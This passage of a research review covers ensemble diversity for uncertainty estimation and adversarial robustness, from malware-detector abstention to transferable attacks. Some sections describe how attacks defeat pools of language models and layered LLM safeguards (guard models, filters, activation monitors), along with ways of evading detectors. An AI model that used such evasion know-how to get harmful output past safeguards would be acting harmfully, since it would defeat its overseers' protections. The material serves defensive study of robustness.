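| Confident but opposed | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 2 of 3 | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
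| Mild disagreement | 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 of 3 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| All confident | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

When all the filters are unsure, the email probably has features of both spam and ordinary mail. When they are confident but opposed, at least one is badly wrong, which suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify the email. The average is 0.65 in both cases, so its entropy is the same too. The vote split has a different limitation: when all the filters vote the same way, it is the same whether they are unsure or confident. A designer who wants to catch every doubtful email should therefore set a limit on the entropy of the average, and one who mainly wants to catch unfamiliar emails should set it on disagreement.

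Experiments mostly support using disagreement to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) compared measures on networks trained on CIFAR-10. Mutual information separated familiar from unfamiliar images most reliably, though this can depend on the kind of change. A measure that is zero whenever the members' top labels agree gave a weaker signal.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a test in which five networks trained on the hospital records of intensive-care patients had to flag newborns as unfamiliar. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher warning score than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Mutual information, which measures disagreement between the networks, scored 0.752, and the confidence of the top label scored 0.701. The test used only one trained ensemble, so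 part of the gap could be due to chance.

### Outlier detection with random subsets of features

Combining different views of the data can also reveal outliers in unlabelled data. Many outlier detectors score a record by its distance from the others, but this works poorly when the data has many features. The book chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* explains that almost all pairs of points are then about equally far apart.

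Suppose a record has 100 independent features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its squared distance from the centre averages about 100, with a standard deviation of 14. If one faulty sensor gives a reading of 5, the expected squared distance rises only to 124, which is not unusual. If the distance is calculated from only five features, including the faulty one, its expected square is about 29, compared with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3 when there is no fault.

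Lazarevic and Kumar (2005) used this effect in *Feature bagging for outlier detection*. They ran a detector many times, each time on a small random subset of the features, and combined the scores. On several synthetic and real data sets, they reported "non-trivial improvements" over the detector on its own.

The ensemble's benefit depends on how the scores are combined. In the example above, only 5% of the five-feature subsets include the faulty sensor. Averaging the raw squared distances over many subsets would give the full distance on a smaller scale, so the ensemble improves on the full distance only if a few very high scores can decide the result. According to *Class FeatureBagging*, a documentation page for the ELKI data-mining toolkit, the method also makes sense only with repeated runs of one algorithm, because different algorithms give scores on incompatible ranges.

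### Deep ensembles on unfamiliar data

The usual method for neural networks is the deep ensemble. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed it as a way to measure uncertainty in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). A developer trains about five copies of a network on all the training data, each with its own random starting weights and order of examples, and averages their probabilities. Light adversarial training is optional. Bagging, which trains each network on a random resample of the data, made the results worse because each network saw fewer distinct examples.

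Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. No digit label is right for a letter, so a good system should spread its probability widely across the digits. As they added networks, the entropy of the predictions on letters rose much faster than with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network repeatedly with random units switched off. The ensemble agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Disagreement can therefore fail to flag an unfamiliar input that resembles something in the training data.

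They also considered a system that answers only when its confidence is above a chosen threshold. On a mix of digits and letters, dropout was often wrong even at high confidence, while deep ensembles were wrong much less often. Using more networks also lowered the error on ordinary ImageNet photographs, from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran a larger test on inputs that look different from the training data but keep their original labels. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures, and measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right 60% of the time has a gap of 30 points. The table gives the median and upper quartile over the distorted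 sets, in percentage points. Temperature scaling rescales one network's confidence to match its accuracy on ordinary data.

| Test | Single network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 17.4 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

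The ensemble's advantage was largest under strong distortion, and five members provided most of it. But every method got worse as distortion grew. On a harder task, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria were also given DNA from 60 others. Ensembles did best, but even their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right less than 65% of the time.

### Malware detectors that can answer "uncertain"

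Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, applied abstention to PDFrate, which uses a random forest to detect malicious PDF files. If v is the share of trees that vote "malicious", they define the agreement as

A = 2 · |v − 0.5|

The agreement score A is 1 when the trees vote unanimously and 0 when they split evenly. When A is below 0.5, meaning that between 25% and 75% of the trees vote "malicious", the detector returns "uncertain".

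On 100,000 documents from a real network, 273 of them malicious, the rule marked 0.46% of the harmless files as uncertain when used with a forest trained on more than 100,000 other documents. The number of harmless files labelled malicious fell from 150 to 55, and the forest still labelled all 273 malicious files correctly.

Smutz and Stavrou then tried nine kinds of attack from earlier studies, with 100 files each. The table shows the results for six of them against a weaker forest, trained on only 10,000 documents.

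| Attack | Labelled harmless | Uncertain | Labelled malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy content added, attacker knows only the features | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Decoy content added, attacker also knows the training data and type of model | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Gradient attack on a substitute SVM | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Malicious script put into a harmless PDF | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Malicious program put into a harmless PDF | 77 | 23 | 0 |
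| Malicious PDF hidden inside a harmless PDF | 93 | 7 | 0 |

The better-trained forest labelled none of the files with an inserted script or program as harmless, but it still passed 81 of the 100 hidden PDFs. In one decoy attack on this forest, a majority vote would have missed 84 of 100 files, and allowing an "uncertain" answer reduced that to seven. Most of the remaining 93 still needed a second check, which is practical when so few ordinary files need one.

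They also used a random forest to detect Android malware, leaving one malware family at a time out of the training data. On average, it labelled 75% of the unseen family uncertain and 8% malicious, while Drebin's linear SVM had detected 51%. This comparison favours the forest, because it also labelled about 5% of harmless apps uncertain or malicious in the ordinary tests, while the SVM's false-alarm rate was 1%.

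Random subsets of features were essential in a further experiment with 100 SVMs on PDF files. When the members differed only in their training examples, the ensemble flagged none of the files from a gradient attack on a single SVM. When each SVM used a random 10% of the features, the ensemble flagged 99 of 100 files in one version of the attack and 92 in the other. With 12.5% of the features, it flagged only five in the first version and one in the second. The share of harmless files it recognised was almost the same in both settings, 93% and 94%, so a designer who tuned the ensemble on ordinary files alone would have had no reason to choose the safer one.

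### Whether one larger network does as well

An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much storage as one of them, and five times as much computation to train and run. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether a single larger network could provide the same benefits. They tested ensembles on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and altered or newly collected versions of both. The members disagreed more on the altered and new images than on the originals. But among images that left the individual members equally unsure, disagreement was nearly the same for both groups. Disagreement rose overall because more of the altered and new images made each network unsure by itself, and a single network can also detect that.

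They then compared an ensemble of four standard networks with one wider network. The squared error of their probabilities was the same, at 0.084 on ordinary images and 0.210 on newly collected ones. The wider network also tended to improve on the same images as the ensemble (correlation 0.81 on the ordinary images and 0.76 on the new ones). Across more than 200 single networks, accuracy on ordinary images largely predicted accuracy on changed ones. Ensembles followed the same trend, even when their members had different designs.

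Ovadia and colleagues, by contrast, had found that doubling the number of filters in their single networks did not improve accuracy or calibration under medium and strong distortion. They compared a network with a wider version of itself, whereas Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble with a wider network that already matched it on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues accept that ensembles are a dependable way to improve a model, and that training one network to match them is not always straightforward. The changed images in their study all belonged to known classes, so it does not show how well one network flags a class it has never seen.

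Designers can also train an ensemble's members to disagree. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) added a reward for disagreement to the training of several hundred ensembles. The reward improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks but harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large ones. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 71.5% with no reward to 71.1% with a moderate one and 70.2% with a strong one.

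Their explanation is that large networks are already right and confident on most inputs. Suppose that three networks each give the correct label a probability of 0.98. They can disagree only if at least one becomes less accurate. If one drops to 0.38, the average falls to 0.78. Small networks make more mistakes, so they have more room for useful disagreement. Abe and colleagues also found that the best ensembles combined the strongest networks, even though these gave very similar predictions.

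### Different features under changed conditions

Ensemble members that rely on different features can still help when conditions change, according to Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. A spurious feature is one that goes with a label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In their example, every training picture of a cow shows grass, and every camel has brown fur. Two networks both use the animal's shape, but the first also uses the background and the second also uses the fur. Given a picture of a brown dog on grass, the first network scores dog, cow and camel at (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the second at (0.4, 0, 0.6). Both networks choose the wrong animal, but the average of their scores, (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), correctly favours the dog.

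One experiment tested model averaging on images of digits surrounded by 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the digit in training but often not in the test. When the patches were wrong 70% of the time, two networks with different starting weights were 71% and 72% accurate, and their average was 79% accurate. When the patches were wrong 90% of the time, the networks were only 26% and 27% accurate, and their average was 29% accurate. In a version with only one spurious feature, averaging helped little because both networks learned to use it.

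The study compares an ensemble only with its own members, so it does not refute the finding that a larger network can do as well. In its theoretical model, adding a member that has learned no reliable features can make the ensemble worse than the better member alone. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) adds that diversity alone is not an efficient way to cope with changed conditions, and that the networks must also have a built-in tendency to prefer the right features.

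The dog also shows that averaging and abstaining can conflict. The ensemble labels it correctly, but a rule that abstains when members disagree would probably withhold the answer, since one member favours cow and the other camel.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Deep ensembles remain a standard method, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes five members as common, with little gain from adding more. In *probly* (2026), a benchmark on ImageNet, deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at flagging unfamiliar images, but not clearly better at selective prediction, which means deciding which ordinary inputs to leave unanswered.

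Disagreement is a less reliable warning for some other kinds of model. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that process data about connected objects. Separately trained copies learned nearly the same function and kept agreeing even when conditions changed and their errors grew. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) covers networks that stand in for engineering simulations. It also warns that ensembles with strongly correlated members show little uncertainty even when their shared prediction is wrong.

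*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) compared disagreement between models with the models' own uncertainty and with total uncertainty as ways to flag unusual inputs. Disagreement was clearly best for neural networks on every data set, but not always for boosted trees. This is probably because unfamiliar inputs often end up in parts of a tree that contain several classes, so each tree's own prediction is uncertain.

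*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that disagreement measures the members' uncertainty about which label fits, rather than whether the input belongs to any known class. With more training data, the members agree more, but a truck is just as unfamiliar to a classifier of cats and dogs. This argument does not contradict the good benchmark results, but it means developers should retest the alarm whenever they retrain on more data.

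### Why an attacker can avoid the alarm

Disagreement can't flag an attack that makes the whole ensemble confidently wrong, because such an attack also keeps disagreement low. Suppose an attacker with white-box access to three two-label networks changes an input to raise the average probability of the wrong label. If the average reaches 0.98, each member must give that label at least 0.94, since the other two can give it at most 1. The vote is then unanimous, and the entropy of the average is only 0.14 bits. Disagreement is that entropy minus the members' average entropy, so it is at most 0.14 bits, compared with 0.65 for the confident but opposed filters in the table.

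Abstention can still make evasion harder, because the attacker must get three quarters of the trees, instead of half, to classify a PDF as harmless. Whether this is possible depends on the perturbation budget and on how much the ensemble members have in common. In Smutz and Stavrou's tests, the share of decoy files labelled harmless rose from 2% to 33% when the attacker knew the training data and type of model as well as the features. All their attacks came from earlier studies and were not designed to avoid the "uncertain" answer, so these figures probably understate what an adaptive attack could do. Attackers have since defeated ensembles of detectors by optimising against all the members at once.

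Attacks sometimes succeed without optimisation. Malicious PDFs were hidden inside harmless ones, in compressed data that PDFrate did not unpack. Its trees could use only features of the harmless outer file, so most of them agreed that it was safe. The same malicious PDF scored at least 97.6% once unpacked, which shows that the fault lay in the features rather than the forest.

Smutz and Stavrou suggest keeping the training data secret and hiding the exact vote share from users, because an attacker could use the vote share to check whether each edit has helped. This slows down only attackers who have no good copy of the model.

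## Why one manipulated input often fools many models

Research on transfer, in which an input made for one model also fools another, goes back to 2013, according to *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). The first experiments, on handwritten digits, tested for transfer between different models and between models trained on separate parts of the data. Researchers have since found it with photographs and in malware detectors and language models.

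Transfer undermines the simplest argument for ensembles, that an input made to fool one member will probably leave the others unaffected. Suppose that an altered input fools one member with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂, and that ρ is the correlation between the two failures. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the probability that it fools both as

p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

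If two ensemble members each fail on 30% of manipulated inputs and their failures are independent, both fail on 9% of them. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, both fail on about 22%. The second member then stops only 28% of the inputs that fool the first, compared with 70% if the failures were independent.

### Similar gradients

Transfer is easiest to explain for linear models. An attacker with an l2 budget of ε does best to move the input directly against the substitute's weights. If another linear model has weights w, and c is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, the attack lowers that model's margin by

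ε · ‖w‖ · c

When c is 1, the attack works as well as one made for the second model. When c is 0, it has no effect.

Suppose two models, A and B, both have weights of length 1. Model A resembles the substitute (c = 0.9) and has a margin of 1.5 on some input, while model B resembles it less (c = 0.3) and has a margin of 0.9 on the same input. After an attack with a budget of 0.5, A still has the larger margin, 1.05 against 0.75. After an attack with a budget of 2, A's margin is −0.3 and B's is 0.3, so only B still classifies the input correctly.

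*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* proves this reversal in general. If an attack on the best-fitting model is strong enough, then of any two linear models with weights of equal length, the one less similar to the best-fitting model always has the smaller loss. Models that differ only by a parallel shift of the boundary gain no robustness from that difference, because their weights point in the same direction.

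Similarly, for any kind of classifier, two models' error rates on a set of attacked inputs can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree. If an attack makes one model wrong on 90% of inputs and a second model disagrees with it on 20%, the second is wrong on at least 70%. In tests with small decision trees that fitted the data about equally well, an attack on the best tree did less damage to trees whose answers on ordinary data differed more from the best tree's.

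The paper proposes keeping such trees in reserve and switching to one after an attack. An attacker who has several of the trees could target them together. Switching still helped in an experiment that tested this, but the paper does not claim that any measure of diversity guarantees protection. Releasing more trees also made it easier to reconstruct their training data.

For neural networks, gradients take the place of the weights. In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) found that the best changes for fooling a substitute and its target were more similar when the two models' gradients were more closely aligned. A designer can calculate this alignment quickly, without running any attack. Alignment is only a relative measure of the damage, which also depends on the size of the target's gradients.

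### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

An attacker can usually choose from many directions in which to change an input. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, counted how many mutually perpendicular changes would fool a network. Suppose the network is roughly linear near the input, and the largest allowed change along the gradient raises the error five times as much as the attacker needs. A change of the same size in another direction then works if its cosine with the gradient is at least 1/5. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so up to 25 such directions can exist.

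With two fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits, they found an average of 44 such directions per image for the first network, and about 25 of these also fooled the second. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, only about two of 15 directions also fooled the second network, though random mixtures still fooled it 63% of the time. The changes had an l2 size of 5, equivalent to shifting each of an image's 784 pixels by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a person could easily see them.

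Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between the decision boundaries of logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network, on digits and on Android malware. For most pairs, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input, so an attacker who pushes an input slightly past the first boundary will usually cross the second as well. Adversarial training, in the form used at the time, widened the average gap between two networks' boundaries from 0.32 to 0.63. The attacker had to move an input about 1.64 to reach the first boundary, so about 2.3 was enough to cross both, well within the allowed distance of 5.

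Some attacks transfer without any substitute model. Tramèr and colleagues took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted each test image along the difference between them. The digits were still easy to read, but accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear model, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from nearly 100% to 76% for a convolutional network. When the same method was applied to malware, changing fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average, a linear detector's accuracy fell to 65% and a neural network's to 72%. Because the attack uses only the data, this part of transfer comes from the data.

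Manipulated inputs do not always transfer between models, however. Tramèr and colleagues marked images of the digits 3 and 7 by changing two central pixels, which had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear model cannot use this mark, because neither pixel alone distinguishes a 3 from a 7, but a quadratic model can use it by multiplying the two values. Before the change, more than 60% of manipulated inputs transferred between the two models. Afterwards, each model was still easy to fool, but the manipulations that fooled one did not fool the other, so an attacker had to combine them to fool both. An ensemble needs this kind of diversity, but Tramèr and colleagues had to alter the data to produce it, and they left open whether any real data set has this property.

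### Fragile features that every model learns

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that independently trained models have the same weaknesses because the data contain patterns that really do predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that helps, so different networks learn the same fragile ones.

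They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With the two labels written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst change the budget allows to every input. A fragile feature, which they call non-robust, is useful but not robust.

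Their main experiment tested whether fragile features alone are enough to learn from:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. Assign each class a different target class by a fixed rule, for example cat to dog.
3. Alter each training image slightly, until the network gives it the target label.
4. Give the altered image that label. A person still sees a cat, but the label is now "dog".
5. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

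If the new network had learned what a person sees, it would call every real cat a dog and get almost everything wrong. It was right 43.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second version, the target classes were random, so the visible content had almost no connection with the labels, and the new network was right 63.3% of the time. A network trained normally was right 95.3% of the time. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 64.4%, 87.9% and 96.6%.

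Ilyas and colleagues also ran the opposite test, building training images that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. A new network trained normally on these images resisted some attacks, although its training included no manipulated inputs.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes training five network designs on images that had been manipulated to fool a ResNet-50, a standard design, and relabelled with the class it wrongly assigned them. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that ResNet-50's manipulated inputs fooled most often. Five designs are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that designs differ in how readily they learn the same fragile features. An ensemble whose members all train on the same data would then share these weaknesses even if their designs differ, unless the training discourages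 it.

Some manipulated inputs have another cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed manipulated inputs that do not transfer between models and found that a network could not learn a good classifier from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of trained weights. An ensemble should correct these well, since the other members have different weights. It should help much less when an input exploits fragile features that all the members have learned.

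### Attackers combine models too

An attacker can use several substitute models and look for one altered input that fools them all. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-Based Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to ordinary training, with the substitutes as training examples and the unknown target as a test example. An input that fools only one substitute may depend on a quirk of that model, just as a network trained on a few examples may learn their quirks.

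Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, measured the benefit on 1,000 photographs with an l-infinity budget of 16/255. The table shows the average share of altered photographs that nine target models misclassified. The attacker used none of these models as substitutes. Four were transformers, which differ in design from the convolutional substitutes, and five had some defence.

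| How the attacker made the inputs | Four transformers | Five defended models | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One substitute | 23% | 32% | 28% |
| Slightly altered copies of existing networks | 25% | 34% | 30% |
| Average of four different substitutes | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| Common Weakness Attack | 40% | 46% | 43% |
| Many variants sampled around a trained network | 71% | 57% | 63% |

Diversity helps attackers as well as defenders. Averaging four different substitute models nearly doubled the attack's success. Slightly altered copies added little, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the copies' lack of diversity.

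Chen and colleagues' Common Weakness Attack looks for an input that is close to the worst case for every substitute and stays harmful if the input or the model changes a little. In their tests on 31 target models, it beat simple averaging by a wide margin on the best-defended ones. It did worse than averaging in the newer comparison, so its advantage may depend on which substitutes and targets a study uses.

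Using four substitutes instead of one affected the defended models very differently. The adversarially trained network's misclassification rate rose only from 40.6% to 43.4%. The rate was still 39.7% under a weaker attack, and it includes every mistake, so many of these were probably photographs that the network would have got wrong anyway. For a defence meant to clean the image before classifying it, the rate rose from 58.5% to 93.8%.

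### How many attacks does it take to defeat a whole pool?

An attacker facing many models might use a few different inputs, each of which defeats some of them. Neither transfer rates, which measure the effect of one input across models, nor individual attack success, which measures a separate attack on each model, covers this case. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that does. It defines systemic adversarial robustness as the smallest number of distinct attacks that together compromise a given share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool.

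Suppose a pool has eight models and an attacker can defeat each of them. If one input defeats all eight, the score is 1/8, or 0.125. If every model needs its own input, the score is 1. Individual attack success is 100% in both cases, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. If no set of inputs reaches the required share, the score is 1 by definition.

Finding the smallest set of attacks is a version of the set cover problem, which is NP-hard. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore use a greedy method: they search for one input that defeats as many models as possible, remove those models from the pool, and repeat until they have defeated the required share. If each search finds an input that defeats at least a fraction α of the most remaining models any single input could defeat, then defeating τ models takes at most 1 + (ln τ)/α times the smallest possible number of attacks. For 17 of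 20 models and perfect searches (α = 1), that is at most about 3.8 times the minimum. Nobody can observe α in practice, so a weak search can make a pool look more robust than it is.

They first tested three pools of 20 digit classifiers:

- In the low-diversity pool, all the networks had one hidden layer and the same training data, and they differed only in their starting weights. Their average accuracy was 98.0%.
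- The medium-diversity pool kept the design but varied the training examples, the random distortions applied to them and other training settings. Its average accuracy was 98.3%.
- The high-diversity pool also varied the design, with 16 convolutional networks of several kinds and four of the simpler ones. Its average accuracy was 99.2%.

The high-diversity pool scored much higher than the other two at an l-infinity budget of 0.05, and still scored higher at larger budgets. Its networks, unlike those in the other pools, are mostly convolutional, which may make each of them harder to attack. Since the score is 1 when the attacker cannot reach the required share, some of the gap could come from stronger individual networks.

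The next experiment tested distillation, which trains models on the outputs of another model, the teacher. A teacher network with 99.5% accuracy labelled 240,000 images of digits, and 20 networks from the high-diversity pool trained further on those labels. The number of attacks needed to defeat 85% of the pool fell substantially, but individual attack success barely changed, so a developer who tested each network separately would have missed the effect. Because the networks also trained on the same images, the experiment can't separate the teacher's influence from that of the shared data.

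### Language models with a common teacher

Developers often train language models on text written by a stronger model, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues repeated the test on language models. They counted a model as compromised if an attack made it give a harmful answer. One pool had five Qwen models and one Llama model, and another had eight models from five developers. Both pools were trained first on text from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then on text from Anthropic's Claude. The table gives the average number of distinct attacks needed per harmful request.

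| Pool | Share to compromise | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 | After DeepSeek-R1 and Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | all | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Six models | half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Eight models | all | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Eight models | half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

Training on DeepSeek-R1's text made a clear difference only in the larger pool, and Claude's text mattered most in the smaller one. The paper is inconsistent about which Claude version it used. The abstract and main results name Claude Opus 4.6, but the introduction and appendix attribute the training text to Claude Opus 4.5.

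In a third pool, of ten small models, the score for compromising 85% of them fell by 15.0% after training on DeepSeek-R1's text, while individual robustness fell by 5.3%. The gap was smaller than with the digit classifiers because each model also became easier to attack. A language model that gives a harmful answer without any attack also counts as compromised, so training that weakens a model's tendency to refuse would also lower the score. The original models in the six-model pool had no safety training. The results are good evidence that these pools became easier to defeat, but weaker evidence that the models inherited specific flaws from their teacher.

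### Correlated mistakes on ordinary questions

Language models also make the same mistakes when nobody is attacking them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of 349 models the figure was 42%, against 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

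Even independent models would agree on wrong answers more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. But for an ensemble, it makes little difference why the members agree on a wrong answer. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it marks shared mistakes as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

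Averaging numerical estimates can help little when their errors are strongly correlated, as the variance formula given earlier shows. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. If the three models are about equally accurate, averaging their forecasts removes only about 15% of the error variance. The study cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, and at 0.2, averaging three forecasts removes 53%. This comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. Surprising events also make every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

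*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied small models' rough numerical estimates of unknown quantities. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme cases. Repeated answers from one model varied independently around that model's average, so averaging them cancels the random part of its error but leaves the systematic part. In three of four comparisons, combining up to 15 models barely reduced the systematic part either. Faulty reference answers could also produce shared errors, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions, and removing them made little difference.

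Models in an ensemble can also agree on dangerous mistakes. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested four ensembles of three models on medical questions. Many of the high-risk errors were unanimous, so sending answers to human review only when members disagreed would have missed them. In safety, the ensembles were generally closer to their average member than to their safest one.

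### Combined safeguards

Developers often put several safeguards around a language model, expecting one to catch what another misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested seven safeguards, including a text filter, a separate guard model and detectors that read the language model's internal activity. The control was two independent attacks on the unprotected model. These succeeded on many of the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so the correlation between two safeguards would have to be higher than that to show that the safeguards themselves share a weakness.

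Only five of the 21 pairs exceeded this level, by at most 0.026, far less than the measurement error. Some requests are easier than others to get answered, and allowing for this removed 71% of the association among pairs without the guard model. The safeguards' failures were correlated, but the study could not attribute this to similarities in how they work. The formula for joint failure does not apply to these correlations, because each safeguard faced its own attack.

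In every comparison precise enough to tell, attacks on the complete set of safeguards succeeded more often than predicted from testing the safeguards separately. The separate tests also underestimated how often the complete set would refuse harmless requests: the predicted rate was 60%, and the actual rate was 83%.

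## Training neural networks to fail differently

Since 2019, researchers have tried to stop manipulated images from transferring between the members of an ensemble by training the members together. Most of their methods add a term to the loss that penalises some kind of similarity:

total loss = members' own losses + weight × similarity penalty

The methods differ mainly in whether they compare the ensemble members' predictions, gradients or weak features. Nearly all the results below are for ensembles of ResNet-20, a small image network with about 0.27 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 0.01 to 0.03. A budget of 0.03 is slightly smaller than the usual 8/255.

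### Different wrong labels: ADP

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, compared the probabilities that ensemble members give to the wrong labels. They argued against simply having members make different mistakes on ordinary images, because deep networks get almost all their training images right and can make different mistakes only by getting more images wrong. Every member should give a picture of a dog a high probability of being a dog, but one member can divide the remaining probability among car, frog and ship, while another divides it among plane, truck and cat. A change that pushes the first member towards "frog" is then less likely to do the same to the second.

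To measure this, they take each member's probabilities, delete the entry for the correct label and scale the rest to a vector of length 1. Diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span. With two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 0 if both members favour the same wrong labels in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no wrong label in common. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), minimises

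sum of the members' losses − α · H(average prediction) − β · log(diversity)

where H is the entropy. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect without the entropy term. Diversity depends only on the proportions among the wrong labels, so the ordinary loss can still push all of their probabilities to zero. The entropy term keeps the members unsure. At the optimum, each member gives the correct label a probability F that satisfies

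1/F = (α/K) · ln(F(L − 1)/(1 − F))

for K members and L labels. With their settings of α = 2, three members and ten labels, F is about 0.59. Each member then gives about 0.14 to each of three wrong labels, and no two members share a wrong label.

In tests with three ResNet-20s, ADP raised the members' error rates on ordinary images from 8.3–8.7% to 9.3–9.9%, but the ensemble's error rate fell slightly, from 6.8% to 6.6%. Training took only about 10% longer. After a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.02, the ADP ensemble labelled 30.4% of images correctly, compared with 6.6% for an ordinary ensemble. Most of this robustness disappeared when other researchers ran the attack for more steps. Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training, which raised accuracy under the ten-step attack from 32.8% to 36.2%.

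### Different gradients: GAL

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, compared gradients. If the gradients of two members point the same way, a single change harms both. Their penalty, the gradient alignment loss (GAL), uses the cosine of the angle between each pair of gradients:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gᵢ, gⱼ)), summed over all pairs of members

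The exponential puts more weight on the most similar pair. If three members have pairwise cosines of 0.8, 0 and 0, a small reduction in the first cosine lowers the penalty more than twice as much as an equal reduction in either of the others.

Kariyappa and Qureshi had to change the networks to make this work. A ReLU unit has a slope of zero for negative inputs, which leaves many zeros in the gradient, and training cannot adjust the angle between the networks' gradients through those zeros. They used "leaky" ReLU units instead, which keep a small slope for negative inputs. They also trained on images with added random noise, so that the networks' gradients would differ around each image as well as at the image itself.

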